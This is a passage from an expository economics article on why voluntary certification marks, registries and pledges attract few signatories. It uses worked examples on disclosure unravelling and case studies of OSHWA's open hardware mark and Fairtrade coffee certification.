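# Why Voluntary Ethics Registries and Certification Marks Attract Few Signatories

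## How voluntary schemes work and how to measure who joins

In a voluntary ethics scheme, organisations meet, or publicly promise to meet, a standard of conduct that no law requires. A coffee roaster joins one when it puts the Fairtrade logo on its bags, and an AI developer joins one when it signs a list of safety commitments at a summit. Such schemes are old. The Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat in 1848. In 1894, American fire insurers founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical fittings for a fee, which let careful manufacturers distinguish themselves from careless ones (Dranove and Jin, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, 2010).

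Governments adopted voluntary schemes later, largely because of pollution. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) estimate that there are perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programmes in the United States and more than 300 across the European Union, and report that most attract only a small percentage of eligible firms. This seems odd, since the programmes give firms public credit for good conduct and some ask very little in return. How odd it is depends on what an organisation commits to when it joins and how participation is counted.

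### Marks, registries and pledges

A *certification mark* is a logo or label whose owner licenses it only to those who meet a stated standard. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), in *Certification mark applications*, uses the example of a dishwasher to explain how this differs from an ordinary trademark. The LG logo on the door identifies the brand, while the Energy Star logo beside it shows that the machine met an energy-efficiency standard of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under American law, the owner of a certification mark may not produce or sell goods that carry the mark. According to the law firm Finnegan, the owner must also certify everyone who meets its standards.

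A *registry* is a public list on which organisations enter themselves, a project or a report. Entries may or may not be checked. The US Department of Energy ran a registry of voluntary greenhouse gas reports with little monitoring. Coglianese and Nash cite research by Kim and Lyon which found that its participants reported reductions while their emissions rose.

A *pledge* is a public promise of future conduct, which the signatory makes without first proving that it meets any standard. For example, the EPA launched its 33/50 programme in 1990 and asked companies to pledge to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, with goals of 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995.

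| | What someone checks | Who checks | When | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification mark | Whether the product or organisation meets the standard | The mark's owner, or an auditor it accepts | Before the licence, and often again later | The owner can withdraw the licence |
| Registry | At most, whether the entry is complete and true | The registry's operator, if anyone | At entry or at an update | Correction or removal; often nothing |
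| Pledge | Nothing at signing; later conduct, if anyone looks | The organiser, journalists, campaigners | After signing | Criticism, and sometimes removal from the list |

The table describes pure types, and a scheme's name doesn't reliably indicate its type. Energy Star is legally a certification mark, but reviews by the EPA's Inspector General between 2007 and 2010 found that the government was relying on manufacturers to certify their own products. The agencies have since tightened the procedure. Schemes are better classified by the means of enforcement their sponsors hold. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) calls these means "swords" and lists outside audits, disclosure of members' performance, and sanctions. Because all of them cost money to use, many sponsors do without them.

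### Counting who joined

*Uptake* is the number that joined divided by the number eligible to join. Sponsors tend to publish the number that joined and omit the number eligible, which is the more informative figure.

Performance Track, for years the EPA's flagship voluntary programme, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008. Coglianese and Nash describe a potential pool of hundreds of thousands of facilities. On a cautious reading of 200,000, uptake was 0.29 percent. If the EPA had instead invited only 700 facilities of its own choosing and the same 575 had accepted, uptake would have been 82 percent.

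Sign-up rates for invited and open schemes are not directly comparable, so any comparison should state which type each scheme is. An organiser who draws up an invitation list can favour organisations that seem likely to accept, and everyone on the list has at least heard of the scheme. The denominator for an open scheme includes thousands of organisations whose managers have never considered joining. A company that received a letter and did not sign has probably decided not to, while a company missing from an open registry may not know that the registry exists. In the EPA's 33/50 programme, the administrator wrote to target firms and invited them to join.

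Choosing the denominator takes some judgement even for an open scheme. Performance Track admitted only facilities with good environmental records, so 200,000 overstates how many could have joined immediately. If one facility in twenty had a good enough record, the pool would shrink to 10,000 and uptake would rise to 5.75 percent, which is still low. A rough denominator is enough when a twentyfold change in it doesn't alter the conclusion.

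Schemes also count participation in different units. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the world's most widely adopted environmental scheme. By 2010 it covered 250,000 *facilities* in 155 countries. Energy Star counts 16,000 participating *businesses*, and the Forest Stewardship Council counts more than 150 million *hectares* of forest. A large company may own dozens of facilities, and a few big landowners can account for a great many hectares. Measuring uptake from any of these totals requires a count of the eligible population in the same unit. Some trade associations also require their members to join the association's own scheme, so uptake among members is complete by rule, and only firms outside the association choose freely whether to join.

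### What joining pays and what it costs

An organisation joins when it expects its private gain from joining to exceed the full cost. The terms of this *participation condition* are easy to misestimate because several of them never appear on an invoice.

Firms that join may gain from buyers, access and regulators. Buyers have to notice the mark and care about it, and often they don't. Potoski and Prakash describe an experiment by Hainmueller and Hiscox in which women were more likely to buy clothes when told that the makers belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution. The same information had no effect on men or on shoppers in outlet stores. Access means that someone deals only, or more readily, with members. Ford required its suppliers to certify to ISO 14001, so a parts maker that certified gained access to Ford's business, whatever car buyers thought of the standard. Regulators may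 also go easier on members. After 33/50 began, inspection rates fell by 6.6 percent for participants and rose by 8 percent for other firms, although the EPA had promised participants no special treatment.

If a legislature leaves an industry alone because of a voluntary scheme, every firm in the industry escapes the new law, including the firms that never joined. People often cite this gain, but a small firm can get it without joining, so it does best to let its competitors sign. Only a firm so large that its own signature might sway the legislature has reason to count this gain when deciding whether to join.

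Fees are usually the smallest burden of joining. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), give a range of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility for setting up an ISO 14001 management system and paying an outside auditor to examine it. The managers they interviewed at three certified plants all called the paperwork substantial. Participants must also bring their conduct up to the standard, which can cost nothing or require rebuilding a production line.

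Finally, joining exposes a firm to risk. An outside audit may uncover violations, and regulators may punish a firm for violations that it reports itself. A firm that scores well this year may hesitate to publish the score, since it will have to publish next year's too or explain why it stopped. The sponsor can also tighten the standard once members have spent money to join and would look bad if they left.

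Invented figures for two firms, in thousands of dollars a year, show how these factors affect who joins. Both firms sell the same product to the same customers, but Firm A already meets the standard and Firm B does not.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | 30 | 30 |
| Access to buyers who require the mark | 10 | 10 |
| Fewer inspections | 5 | 5 |
| **Total gain** | **45** | **45** |
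| Fee | 5 | 5 |
| Paperwork and audit | 15 | 15 |
| Changes needed to meet the standard | 0 | 60 |
| Exposure to blame | 5 | 10 |
| **Total cost** | **25** | **90** |
| **Net** | **+20** | **−45** |

Firm A joins and Firm B stays out. The mark is accurate, since every product carrying it meets the standard, but it has changed nobody's conduct. The gain from joining would have to more than double to bring in Firm B, whose membership would make a difference.

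Economists call this *self-selection*, meaning that joiners differ from non-joiners before the scheme has had any effect on them. It makes schemes look more effective than they are. Anyone who compares A with B a year later will find that A, the member, is cleaner, and may credit the mark for the difference. Something similar happened with 33/50. Coglianese and Nash cite work by Vidovic and Khanna, which found that firms had made most of the reductions attributed to the programme before it began. This suggests that the firms joined to claim credit for things they had already done.

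A scheme can also attract the worse firm and lose the better one. If the scheme for the same two firms has no audit of conduct, anyone who files the forms and pays the fee can join. Firm B no longer needs to spend the 60, so its cost falls to 30. Its gain is still 45, so it joins without changing anything. If customers already trust Firm A, so that the logo adds only 5 to its sales instead of 30, A's gain is 20 against a cost of 25. A stays out, which leaves B, the worse firm, as the only member.

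This is *adverse selection*, in which worse performers are more eager to join. The standard example comes from insurance, where, as Milgrom (1981) notes in *Good News and Bad News*, the people most likely to suffer a loss buy the most cover. In the invented case, adverse selection required both a missing check and a good firm with little to gain. If only the check had been missing, both firms would have joined.

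### A reputation that only members can use

Firm A could also skip the scheme, keep behaving well and advertise its own good behavior. Potoski and Prakash think this works badly because outsiders cannot see inside a plant and have little reason to take a company's word for it. A company can also quietly drop its own environmental policy, whereas the rules of a scheme with many members are harder to change.

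They describe what the scheme supplies as a club good, an idea from the economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs. The owner of a club good can exclude outsiders from it, and one member can use it without leaving less for the others. An uncrowded golf course is one example. A good collective reputation is another, because only members may display the logo and a hundred firms can display it at once.

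Only benefits reserved for members can explain why a firm joins. A factory that cuts its waste saves on materials whether or not it belongs to a scheme, so those savings give it no reason to join. The benefit reserved for members is the use of the scheme's name. If that name is worth little to the people a firm deals with, the firm has little reason to join, however good its conduct.

Sponsors who want to make their mark more valuable have to balance strictness against membership. A stricter standard earns more respect, but it costs more to meet, so fewer firms find it worthwhile to join. Each new member helps advertise the mark, but past some point adding members reduces its value because it sets them apart from fewer other firms.

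A sponsor may have little room to relax the standard, as the two firms show. If the sponsor relaxes it so that Firm B needs only 10 worth of changes, B's cost falls from 90 to 40, below its gain of 45, and B joins. But if buyers notice the lower standard and extra sales drop from 30 to 15, each firm's gain falls to 30. B then leaves, and A's net gain falls from 20 to 5.

Coglianese and Nash report a "participation paradox" in which the government programmes with the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members. This happens because governments attach strict entry requirements to generous rewards. The 33/50 programme drew many companies because it was easy to join, and attempts to continue it failed when the EPA tried to add eligibility criteria. Some sponsors use tiers to try to offer both easy entry and large rewards. LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, awards Certified, Silver,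 Gold and Platinum, and each applicant picks the level it considers worth the effort.

Low uptake does not by itself prove that a scheme has failed. A sponsor trying to identify the best tenth of an industry should be concerned if half of it qualifies. Low uptake is a problem when a scheme is meant to change how most of an industry behaves.

### Why silence ought to look bad

In the account so far, an organisation that stays out loses only the gain from joining. According to a well-known argument in economics, it should lose much more, and almost everyone should end up disclosing if disclosure is honest and cheap. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

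Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as much or as little as he likes, but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits what the seller has told them, and the seller, knowing this, tells them everything. Grossman's seller is a monopolist, so the pressure to disclose comes entirely from the buyer's suspicion. Milgrom gets the same result for a salesman who can hide data but cannot falsify it, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

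With many firms, the argument works step by step, in a process economists call *unravelling*. Suppose that firms are evenly split across five quality levels, 1 to 5, and that buyers will pay a firm exactly what they believe its level to be. Buyers cannot tell silent firms apart, so they value each at the average level of the firms still silent.

At the start every firm is silent and the average level is 3. A level-5 firm is getting 3 for something worth 5, so it discloses. A level-4 firm would also gain by disclosing at this point, but the steps are easier to follow one level at a time. Once level 5 has disclosed, the average of the silent firms falls to 2.5, so level 4 discloses. The average then falls to 2, so level 3 discloses, and then to 1.5, so level 2 discloses. Only level 1 is left, so everyone knows that a silent firm is level 1.

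| Levels still silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | What the best silent firm gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The values in the last column shrink at every step. The top firm gains a lot by separating itself from the whole market, while a level-2 firm gains very little by separating itself from level 1. So even a modest cost of disclosure is enough to keep firms below some level from disclosing.

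If disclosure costs 1.25 in fees, audits and forms, a level-5 firm nets 3.75 by disclosing and 3 by staying silent, so it discloses. A level-4 firm then nets 2.75 by disclosing and 2.5 by staying silent, so it also discloses. A level-3 firm would net 1.75 by disclosing and 2 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as do levels 1 and 2. Uptake is 40 percent. If the cost were below 0.5, every firm above level 1 would disclose, and if it were above 2, none would.

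Dranove and Jin conclude from this line of work that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. A missing mark therefore identifies the worst firms only when disclosure is free. With a cost of 1.25, the silent firms have an average quality of 2 and include every level-3 firm in the market. These level-3 firms are of ordinary quality and stay silent because disclosure isn't worth the cost to them.

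Uptake also depends on which firms already disclose. Suppose that level-3 firms were already disclosing, perhaps because a grant once paid for their audits. Only levels 1 and 2 would then be silent, so silence would be worth 1.5. A level-3 firm paying the full 1.25 would net 1.75 and keep disclosing, and uptake would be 60 percent. Two markets with the same firms and costs can therefore settle at different uptake rates.

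More disclosure may not be better. In the example, each disclosure costs 1.25 and improves no product; it only shifts money from silent firms to the firm that discloses. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, Jovanovic (1982) modeled costly disclosure and concluded that markets produce more of it than is best for society. He warned that the result seems to depend on special features of the model, including the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. Disclosure would also have a benefit to weigh against its cost if a scheme pushed firms to improve.

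The chain works only if several conditions hold at once. Buyers must be able to check what a firm discloses, and disclosing must cost little. Buyers must also notice when a firm has said nothing, know roughly what range of quality exists, and be sceptical enough to think worse of the silent firm. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested that scepticism in the laboratory. Quality must lie on a single scale, and everyone must agree that more is better. Finally, every firm must know its own quality. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, credit Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that if some sellers don't know their quality, low-quality sellers who do know theirs can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones.

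Even when all of this holds, a pass-or-fail mark weakens the argument further. If the pass is set at level 4, buyers value firms with the mark at 4.5 and firms without it at 2. A level-3 firm that wants to prove it is better than a level-1 firm can't do so through the mark. Buyers learn even less from a pledge. Because a level-1 firm can sign as easily as a level-5 firm, a signature gives buyers no evidence of present quality that they can check, and they have no good reason to assume that a firm that hasn't signed is at level 1.

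## Open source hardware certification: a free mark with about 3,400 entries

The Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), an American nonprofit, has certified products as open source hardware for free since October 2016. If fees were what kept organisations out of ethical schemes, a free scheme like this should attract many of them. Certification means that the maker has published the design and allows anyone to study, change, build and sell it. In *State of Open Source Hardware 2026*, Michael Weinberg (2026), a long-serving member of OSHWA's board, counted 3,431 certified products from 74 countries at the end of September 2026. Many are circuit boards for hobbyists and engineers, but the directory also lists musical instruments, camping equipment and crochet.

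### A name that nobody owned

Before the scheme, anyone could call a product open source hardware, because nobody owned the phrase or controlled the gear-shaped logo that OSHWA had helped to create. In a 2025 talk, Weinberg recalled that makers and users sometimes expected different things from "open source hardware" and fell out over it. Some sellers used the phrase without intending to share anything, while some companies that did want to share held back because they feared angering the community if they got a detail wrong.

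Copyright covers a program as soon as someone writes it, so a software author can use a licence to permit copying on conditions. Hackaday's *Certification for Open Source Hardware Anounced* (2016) explains why this approach works badly for objects. Copyright covers the code on a chip but not an arbitrary circuit built around the chip, so the circuit's designer would need a patent before having anything to license. OSHWA therefore chose to own a logo, which it can stop companies from putting on closed products. It began consulting the community in June 2015, opened the scheme on 7 October 2016 and registered the logo as a trademark in July 2018.

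### From a short form to a revoked licence

An applicant fills in an online form, which according to Weinberg takes five minutes or less, giving the location of the documentation and the licences for the hardware, software and documentation. A review team then checks that the files and licences meet OSHWA's published definition of open hardware. The reviewers know open hardware but are not necessarily experts in the type of product under review. If a file is missing or a licence is wrong, the team writes back and the applicant can correct it.

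Once the application passes, OSHWA licenses the logo to the maker and issues a unique identifier. The first, US000001, went to a board called OpenLog. The directory entry links to the documentation wherever the maker keeps it.

The certification has no bronze or gold levels. OSHWA requires makers to open everything within their own control, but lets them use closed chips from other suppliers if the datasheets are freely available. Makers must also reply to an email every year to confirm that they still comply.

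OSHWA relies on users to find most faults. Someone who finds a part missing while trying to build from the files can complain, and OSHWA then brings in an expert. The maker can fix the gap, dispute the complaint or withdraw. Weinberg says OSHWA revokes a certification a couple of times a year. It first did so in August 2018, when a project's documentation was no longer available.

The licence agreement between OSHWA and the maker also provides for penalties, which rise with the time since the first notice of a violation.

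| Time since first notice | What OSHWA may do |
|---|---|
| At once | Give the maker 90 days to comply, withdraw or dispute the finding |
| 90 days | Send a second notice and allow 30 more days |
| 120 days | Put the maker or product on a public list of violators |
| 180 days | Fine the maker up to $500 a month |
| One year | Fine the maker up to $1,000 a month |
| Two years | Fine the maker up to $10,000 a month |

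A maker that ignored every notice for two years would owe at most about $15,000, and it could stop the fines at any time by giving up the logo. Weinberg mentions revocations but no fines when describing how disputes end.

Two other terms could put a company off. The maker must cover OSHWA's costs if someone sues over the product, which a corporate lawyer may not like. The maker also cannot claim that the logo shows higher quality. The company can advertise that a product is open, but a buyer who only wants a good circuit board has no reason to look for the mark.

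### Growth in bursts

Weinberg's yearly figures add up to 3,409, slightly below the total of 3,431, but the difference is too small to matter here.

| Year | New certifications | Total at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from October) | 85 | 85 |
| 2017 | 47 | 132 |
| 2018 | 103 | 235 |
| 2019 | 134 | 369 |
| 2020 | 949 | 1,318 |
| 2021 | 390 | 1,708 |
| 2022 | 222 | 1,930 |
| 2023 | 669 | 2,599 |
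| 2024 | 319 | 2,918 |
| 2025 | 259 | 3,177 |
| 2026 (to September) | 232 | 3,409 |

The table appears to show modest growth with two large bursts, although Weinberg describes the growth as steady. A single company accounts for much of the first burst. Adafruit, a New York maker of hobby electronics, submitted 387 boards in 27 days in spring 2020, according to OSH Park's *Adafruit becomes the company with the most certified OSHW* (2020). The whole directory had held 369 entries a few months earlier. Make:'s *Open Source Hardware Certifications for April 2020* (2020), a column in a magazine for hobbyists, counted 269 new entries in April. Make:'s *Open Source Hardware Certifications for May 2020* (2020) counted another 234 and noted that two more companies, Watterott and Olimex, were adding many products.

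The second burst, in 2023, may have a similar cause. According to Weinberg's *Leading Licenses* (2025), makers used the TAPR licence, an older hardware licence, for one certified product in 2022, 110 in 2023 and nine in 2024. This spike suggests that one maker, or a handful, registered a large batch at once.

A few companies have accounted for a large share of the directory from the start. A count of OSHWA's listed entries shows that, of the 85 products certified in 2016, at least 24 came from the electronics company SparkFun and nine from the 3D printer maker LulzBot, together at least 39 percent. When Make:'s *Adafruit Hit 800 Open Source Hardware Certifications* appeared, Adafruit held 27 percent of about 2,939 entries. All other participants combined had certified roughly 2,100 products in about eight years.

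Without a bulk registration, the monthly numbers are small. Make:'s *Open Source Hardware Certifications for July 2025* (2025) reports 43 new products, and its *Open Source Hardware Certifications for December 2025* reports 11. In May 2026, OSHWA added 16, bringing the total to 3,326 by Make:'s count. There are far fewer participating makers than certified products, since each product needs its own entry and OSHWA encourages makers to register substantially new versions separately.

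### How many designs could have joined

Eligible designs are hard to count. A design qualifies if its maker has published complete files under a suitable licence, and these files are scattered across company websites, personal pages and GitHub. OSHWA's directory covers only the designs whose makers applied.

Adding the 387 boards in Adafruit's back catalogue to the 369 products already in the directory at the end of 2019 gives a minimum of about 750 eligible designs, so uptake at that time was at most about half. That limit assumes that every other open design in the world was already certified, which is absurd. If 35,000 designs qualify today, uptake is about 10 percent, and if 350,000 do, it is 1 percent. Both pool sizes are guesses, and the certification data give no reason to prefer one to the other.

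Adafruit's history is better evidence that uptake is low. The company believed in open hardware, knew about the scheme and had certified a few boards to support it, but it left hundreds of eligible boards uncertified for more than three years.

### Why makers leave a free mark alone

In an OSHdata interview that Make: quoted, Adafruit founder Limor Fried said that "the barrier for certification for us was time." The company chose to keep making open hardware rather than stop everything to certify hundreds of boards.

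At five minutes each, 387 forms take about 32 hours, less than one person's working week. Working through OSHWA's checklist takes longer. For each board in an old catalogue, someone has to check that the maker has linked to the original design files, applied an open licence and shown clearly which parts of the product are open.

Certification was free both before and after the spring of 2020, so the fee cannot explain why Adafruit changed its mind. The company expected to make less hardware during the pandemic, which freed some of its staff. Fried also did not know what would happen to Adafruit or its people as deaths rose in New York, and wanted a lasting record that the designs were open. Certification now took less staff time away from other work and was more valuable to the company, so the participation condition was met.

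Fried had also considered waiting for a tool to automate the applications. OSHWA built one, and Gregory's *The future of hardware certification* describes how it takes data from a project's existing documentation so nobody has to retype it. By 2025, Weinberg knew of only one or two users who had applied this way, and said OSHWA had expected the tool to be more popular. Its low use is weak evidence that time is not the barrier. A maker with three products saves perhaps fifteen minutes, and the tool cannot supply files that the maker never published.

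If certification mainly takes time, even a modest benefit should make it worthwhile for a small maker with tidy files, but very few buyers or institutions ask for the mark. The clearest exception is HardwareX, an academic journal for open scientific equipment. It already required submissions to meet the open hardware definition, and in 2021 it began encouraging authors to certify their designs (Weinberg, 2021). A certificate saves the editors a check, but authors can still publish without one, so the journal's policy is much weaker than that of the medical journals that turned away unregistered trials.

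Weinberg hoped that many organisations would hand this checking over to OSHWA, but conceded in 2025 that few had. OSHWA's Open Healthware programme, released in 2026, certifies medical and health devices against stricter rules on documentation and testing. A device must already hold the ordinary certification to qualify, which gives makers who want the second mark a reason to join.

The mark might also become more useful as more makers adopt it. Katherine Scott, an OSHWA board member, told Make: magazine that once a component board has a certificate, projects built on it become easier to certify. But Weinberg reports that the vast majority of entries cite no other certified hardware, and that makers who do use citations often cite earlier versions of their own work.

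The mark adds little for many users because they can check the published files themselves. By Weinberg's rough count, most certified products have their documentation on GitHub, where an engineer can see whether it is complete. A maker with a good reputation in the community needs the logo even less. Customers regarded Adafruit as an open hardware company long before it certified its catalogue.

Boldport's *The license is the license* made a sharper version of this objection while OSHWA was still planning the scheme, and urged OSHWA to scrap it. Boldport, which designs circuit boards, argued that a licence already settles what other people may do with a design, and that makers who dislike the results should pick a different licence or business model. The argument is persuasive for experienced users who read licences, but less so for anyone else. A product can have separate licences for its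 hardware, software and documentation, and many makers apply software licences to objects those licences were never written for. A licence also doesn't guarantee that the files are complete. Reviewers can catch such problems, and Weinberg says the back-and-forth with applicants and users has improved documentation, although he gives no measurements.

Some makers have presumably never heard of the scheme. Adafruit and the companies that stopped after certifying a few products have, but thousands of hobbyists who post one design and move on may not have. Only a survey of makers who haven't certified could show how common this is. Publicity would help with makers who don't know about the mark, but it would do little to persuade those who know about it and see no use for it.

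Other designs would fail the definition. OSHWA has no lower tier, so a company that publishes most of a design's files but keeps one essential file private cannot certify it. Some certified makers also drop out after a user reports a gap in their documentation. The maker may acknowledge the gap but decline to fill it and let OSHWA revoke the certificate.

A company can also decide that full openness no longer suits its business. In December 2025 Prusa, a Czech maker of 3D printers, released files for its Core One printer under its own licence, the Open Community License. Make:'s *Open Source Hardware Certifications for January 2026* (2026) reports Prusa's explanation that software licences leave gaps when applied to physical objects. Whether a design under a custom licence can carry OSHWA's mark depends on the licence's terms. The hardest requirement for a manufacturer to accept is that anyone,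 including a competitor, may build and sell copies. A company that wants its customers to have the files but doesn't want rivals to sell clones is ineligible for the mark, so its absence from the directory isn't evidence of whether the mark is worth having.

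## Fairtrade: more certified supply than buyers will take

Hardly any buyers ask for the open hardware mark, so makers have little reason to apply for it. Growers, by contrast, have a reason to want Fairtrade certification, because companies that use the mark agree to pay them at least a set price. So many growers have joined that they now produce more certified coffee than brands will buy on Fairtrade terms, and they sell only about a quarter of it that way.

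*The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) traces the scheme to 1988, when a church-based organisation in the Netherlands responded to low coffee prices by creating a label called Max Havelaar. Groups in other countries copied it and in 1997 formed an umbrella association, now called Fairtrade International. Its American member left at the end of 2011 and runs a separate label, Fair Trade USA, with the same price rules for coffee.

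### Two decisions to join

Anyone who buys a crop as Fairtrade must pay at least a minimum price, however low the market falls, and also pay a premium to the producer organisation. This is usually a cooperative, whose members vote on how to spend the premium. From 2011 the minimum for washed Arabica coffee was $1.40 a pound and the premium was 20 cents. At those rates a buyer paid $1.60 when the market price was $1.00, and $2.20 when it was $2.00. Fairtrade has since raised the minimum.

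A cooperative that wants to join applies to FLOCERT, the scheme's auditing company, and an inspector visits. The cooperative must be democratically run, account openly for the premium and limit its use of certain farm chemicals. A certificate usually lasts a year. Inspection was free until 2004, when producers began to pay for it. *Fair trade coffee* (2015), a blog post at Club Troppo, lists 2012 fees of €525 to apply and €1,430 to €3,470 for the first inspection, depending on the cooperative's size.

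A brand decides separately whether to sign a licence with the Fairtrade organisation in its country, pay a licence fee, and buy from certified suppliers. It can do this for just one product in its range. In Germany, 509 companies held licences at the end of 2025 and sold 9,051 Fairtrade products between them, according to Fairtrade Deutschland's *Fairness* (2026).

*The Economics of Fair Trade*, by Dragusanu, Giovannucci and Nunn, points out that a certified cooperative has no guarantee that anyone will buy its crop as Fairtrade. If it can't find enough Fairtrade buyers, it sells the rest at the ordinary price, without the label.

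### How much of the certified crop finds a buyer

Fairtrade International's *Monitoring the scope and benefits of Fairtrade* (2026) counts 1,824 certified producer organisations at the end of 2024, with almost 1.9 million farmers and workers. It also reports how much they produced and how much they sold on Fairtrade terms. The last column is calculated from these two volumes.

| Crop, 2024 | Certified output (thousand tonnes) | Sold as Fairtrade (thousand tonnes) | Share sold |
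|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 1,235 | 711 | 58% |
| Cocoa | 708 | 335 | 47% |
| Cane sugar | 481 | 143 | 30% |
| Coffee | 526 | 142 | 27% |
| Tea | 162 | 7 | 5% |

The shares are approximate, because producers report the output and traders report the sales, and some producers may not have reported at all. The coffee sales figure is consistent with the premiums paid. Coffee growers received €57.6 million in premiums, or about €405 a tonne, which is very close to the expected 20 US cents a pound. Growers sold 36 percent of their certified organic coffee as Fairtrade, but only 19 percent of their conventional coffee.

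The world produces roughly 10.5 million tonnes of coffee and 4.5 million tonnes of cocoa a year. Fairtrade-certified output makes up about 5 percent of the coffee and 16 percent of the cocoa, but Fairtrade sales make up only about 1.4 percent of the coffee and 7 percent of the cocoa.

Uptake among growers is harder to measure, but some older figures allow a rough estimate. *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) cites an estimate from the mid-2000s that small coffee producers able to meet the standard could supply about seven times what Fairtrade buyers bought. It also cites a figure of 23 percent for the share of certified coffee that sold as Fairtrade in 2006, which puts certified output at a little over four times sales. On those numbers, about 60 percent of the eligible coffee was already certified, so growers don't fit the idea that voluntary ethical schemes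 attract few members.

### Why growers certify more than they can sell

De Janvry and colleagues explain the surplus by *free entry*. Any cooperative that meets the standard may certify, and nobody caps how many do. Buyers want a limited amount of Fairtrade coffee, so each new member reduces the others' share of sales. Cooperatives keep joining until the expected gain falls to the cost of certifying.

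Suppose buyers want 1 million pounds of certified coffee a year at 20 cents a pound above the market price, and certification costs a cooperative 4 cents for every pound it grows. Suppose also that all certified cooperatives sell the same share of their crop at the higher price.

| Certified crop (million pounds) | Share sold as Fairtrade | Gain per certified pound (cents) | Gain after the cost of certifying (cents) |
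|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 25% | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 17% | 3.3 | −0.7 |

Cooperatives stop joining when the certified crop reaches 5 million pounds, because the $200,000 a year that buyers pay above the market price then only covers the $200,000 a year that cooperatives spend on certification. Doubling the extra payment to 40 cents a pound would help growers only until more cooperatives joined. The certified crop would grow to 10 million pounds, each cooperative would sell a tenth of its coffee at the higher price, and their net gain would return to zero.

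In the full model the extra payment varies with the coffee market. A grower's gain per certified pound is

*s* × (premium + max(0, minimum price − market price)) − *c*

where *s* is the share sold as Fairtrade and *c* is the cost of certifying a pound. When the market price is above the minimum, the second term in the brackets is zero and only the premium is left. Cooperatives certify before they know the year's price, so free entry pushes their *expected* gain to zero. They should lose a little in good years for coffee and win in slumps. The certifiers in each country have no reason to hold entry back, since they earn a fee for every certification.

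To test this, de Janvry and colleagues used the records of an association that buys coffee from about 100 cooperatives in Guatemala and exports it. The records cover 11,602 deliveries and 3,764 export sales between 1997 and 2009. The association had certified all the coffee it sold, so the share it sold as Fairtrade depended on how much buyers would take.

Comparing Fairtrade prices with ordinary ones is normally difficult because the coffees may differ in quality. But the association sometimes split a single delivery and sold part with the label and part without. Since these were the same beans from the same cooperative, shipped in the same month, the difference in price was the value of the label.

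During the slump of 2001 to 2003, Fairtrade coffee sold for around 60 cents a pound more than ordinary coffee, which fetched only about 61 cents. But at the worst of the slump the association could sell just 13 percent of its coffee as Fairtrade, and it never sold more than 28 percent in any year. Averaged over the whole certified crop, the premium was only about 10 cents a pound. A seller free to choose would have sold more coffee as Fairtrade when the price gap was widest, but the association sold a smaller share, most likely because many growers elsewhere had entered the Fairtrade market.

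The label brought in an average of 4.4 cents per certified pound over the 13 years. De Janvry and colleagues estimate that certification cost about 3 cents, which producers had to pay only from 2004, and that the net gain was 2.5 cents. For a typical Guatemalan grower, that meant between $20 and $50 a year, depending on how much the cooperative passed on. From 2005 to 2009, when coffee prices were mostly above the minimum, the association lost 1.2 cents a pound by being certified. It presumably stayed certified as insurance against another slump. Some other Guatemalan cooperatives cancelled their certification, and all of them gave the cost as their main reason.

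The zero-gain result relies on the assumption that cooperatives are alike. A cooperative that has a loyal Fairtrade buyer, or that already met the standard, can keep gaining after the newest entrant no longer does. The argument also covers only money, while some growers value the advice and credit that can come with membership. It still explains the lasting surplus better than any explanation based on growers misjudging the market. In 2024, coffee growers' premiums came to about 5 euro cents per certified pound, before certification costs.

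### Who gained in Costa Rica

Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn followed 329 coffee mills across Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014 and compared each mill with itself over time. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a mill might certify just as it won a big foreign contract. They therefore tested whether certified mills did better specifically in years when the Fairtrade minimum was above the market price, which no mill could control.

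In those years certified mills got higher prices and earned more, and certification also made a mill less likely to close. But the effect on price was small. For each cent that the gap between the Fairtrade price and the market price widened, the average certified mill received 0.11 cents more. Dragusanu and colleagues infer that mills sold only about 11 percent of their eligible coffee as Fairtrade, a lower share than in Guatemala.

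Household surveys showed that, at the average level of certification in a district, farm owners' incomes were 2.2 percent higher. The incomes of the middlemen who transport, store and sell coffee were 2.6 percent lower, because cooperatives had taken over some of their work. The surveys detected no gain for pickers and other unskilled workers, who make up 61 percent of the people in the industry and are the poorest of them.

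The Guatemalan and Costa Rican findings are closer than they first look. Costa Rican farm owners had a real but modest gain of 2.2 percent, and the $20 to $50 a year found in Guatemala equaled 0.6 to 1.5 percent of a coffee household's spending.

Dragusanu and colleagues also interviewed four certified cooperatives about why growers join. Many cooperatives run farm shops, and those that earn well from selling pesticides Fairtrade bans have more to lose by certifying. Growers who expect high coffee prices see less use in a guaranteed minimum price. The most common explanation was that producers turned to Fairtrade when they had trouble selling their coffee any other way. Earlier studies in Costa Rica and Peru found that certified growers tended to have less schooling, and those in Peru also tended to have smaller farms. Through this self-selection, the growers who join are worse off commercially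 than those who stay out, but they are not worse behaved, because they all have to pass the audit.

### What shoppers will pay for

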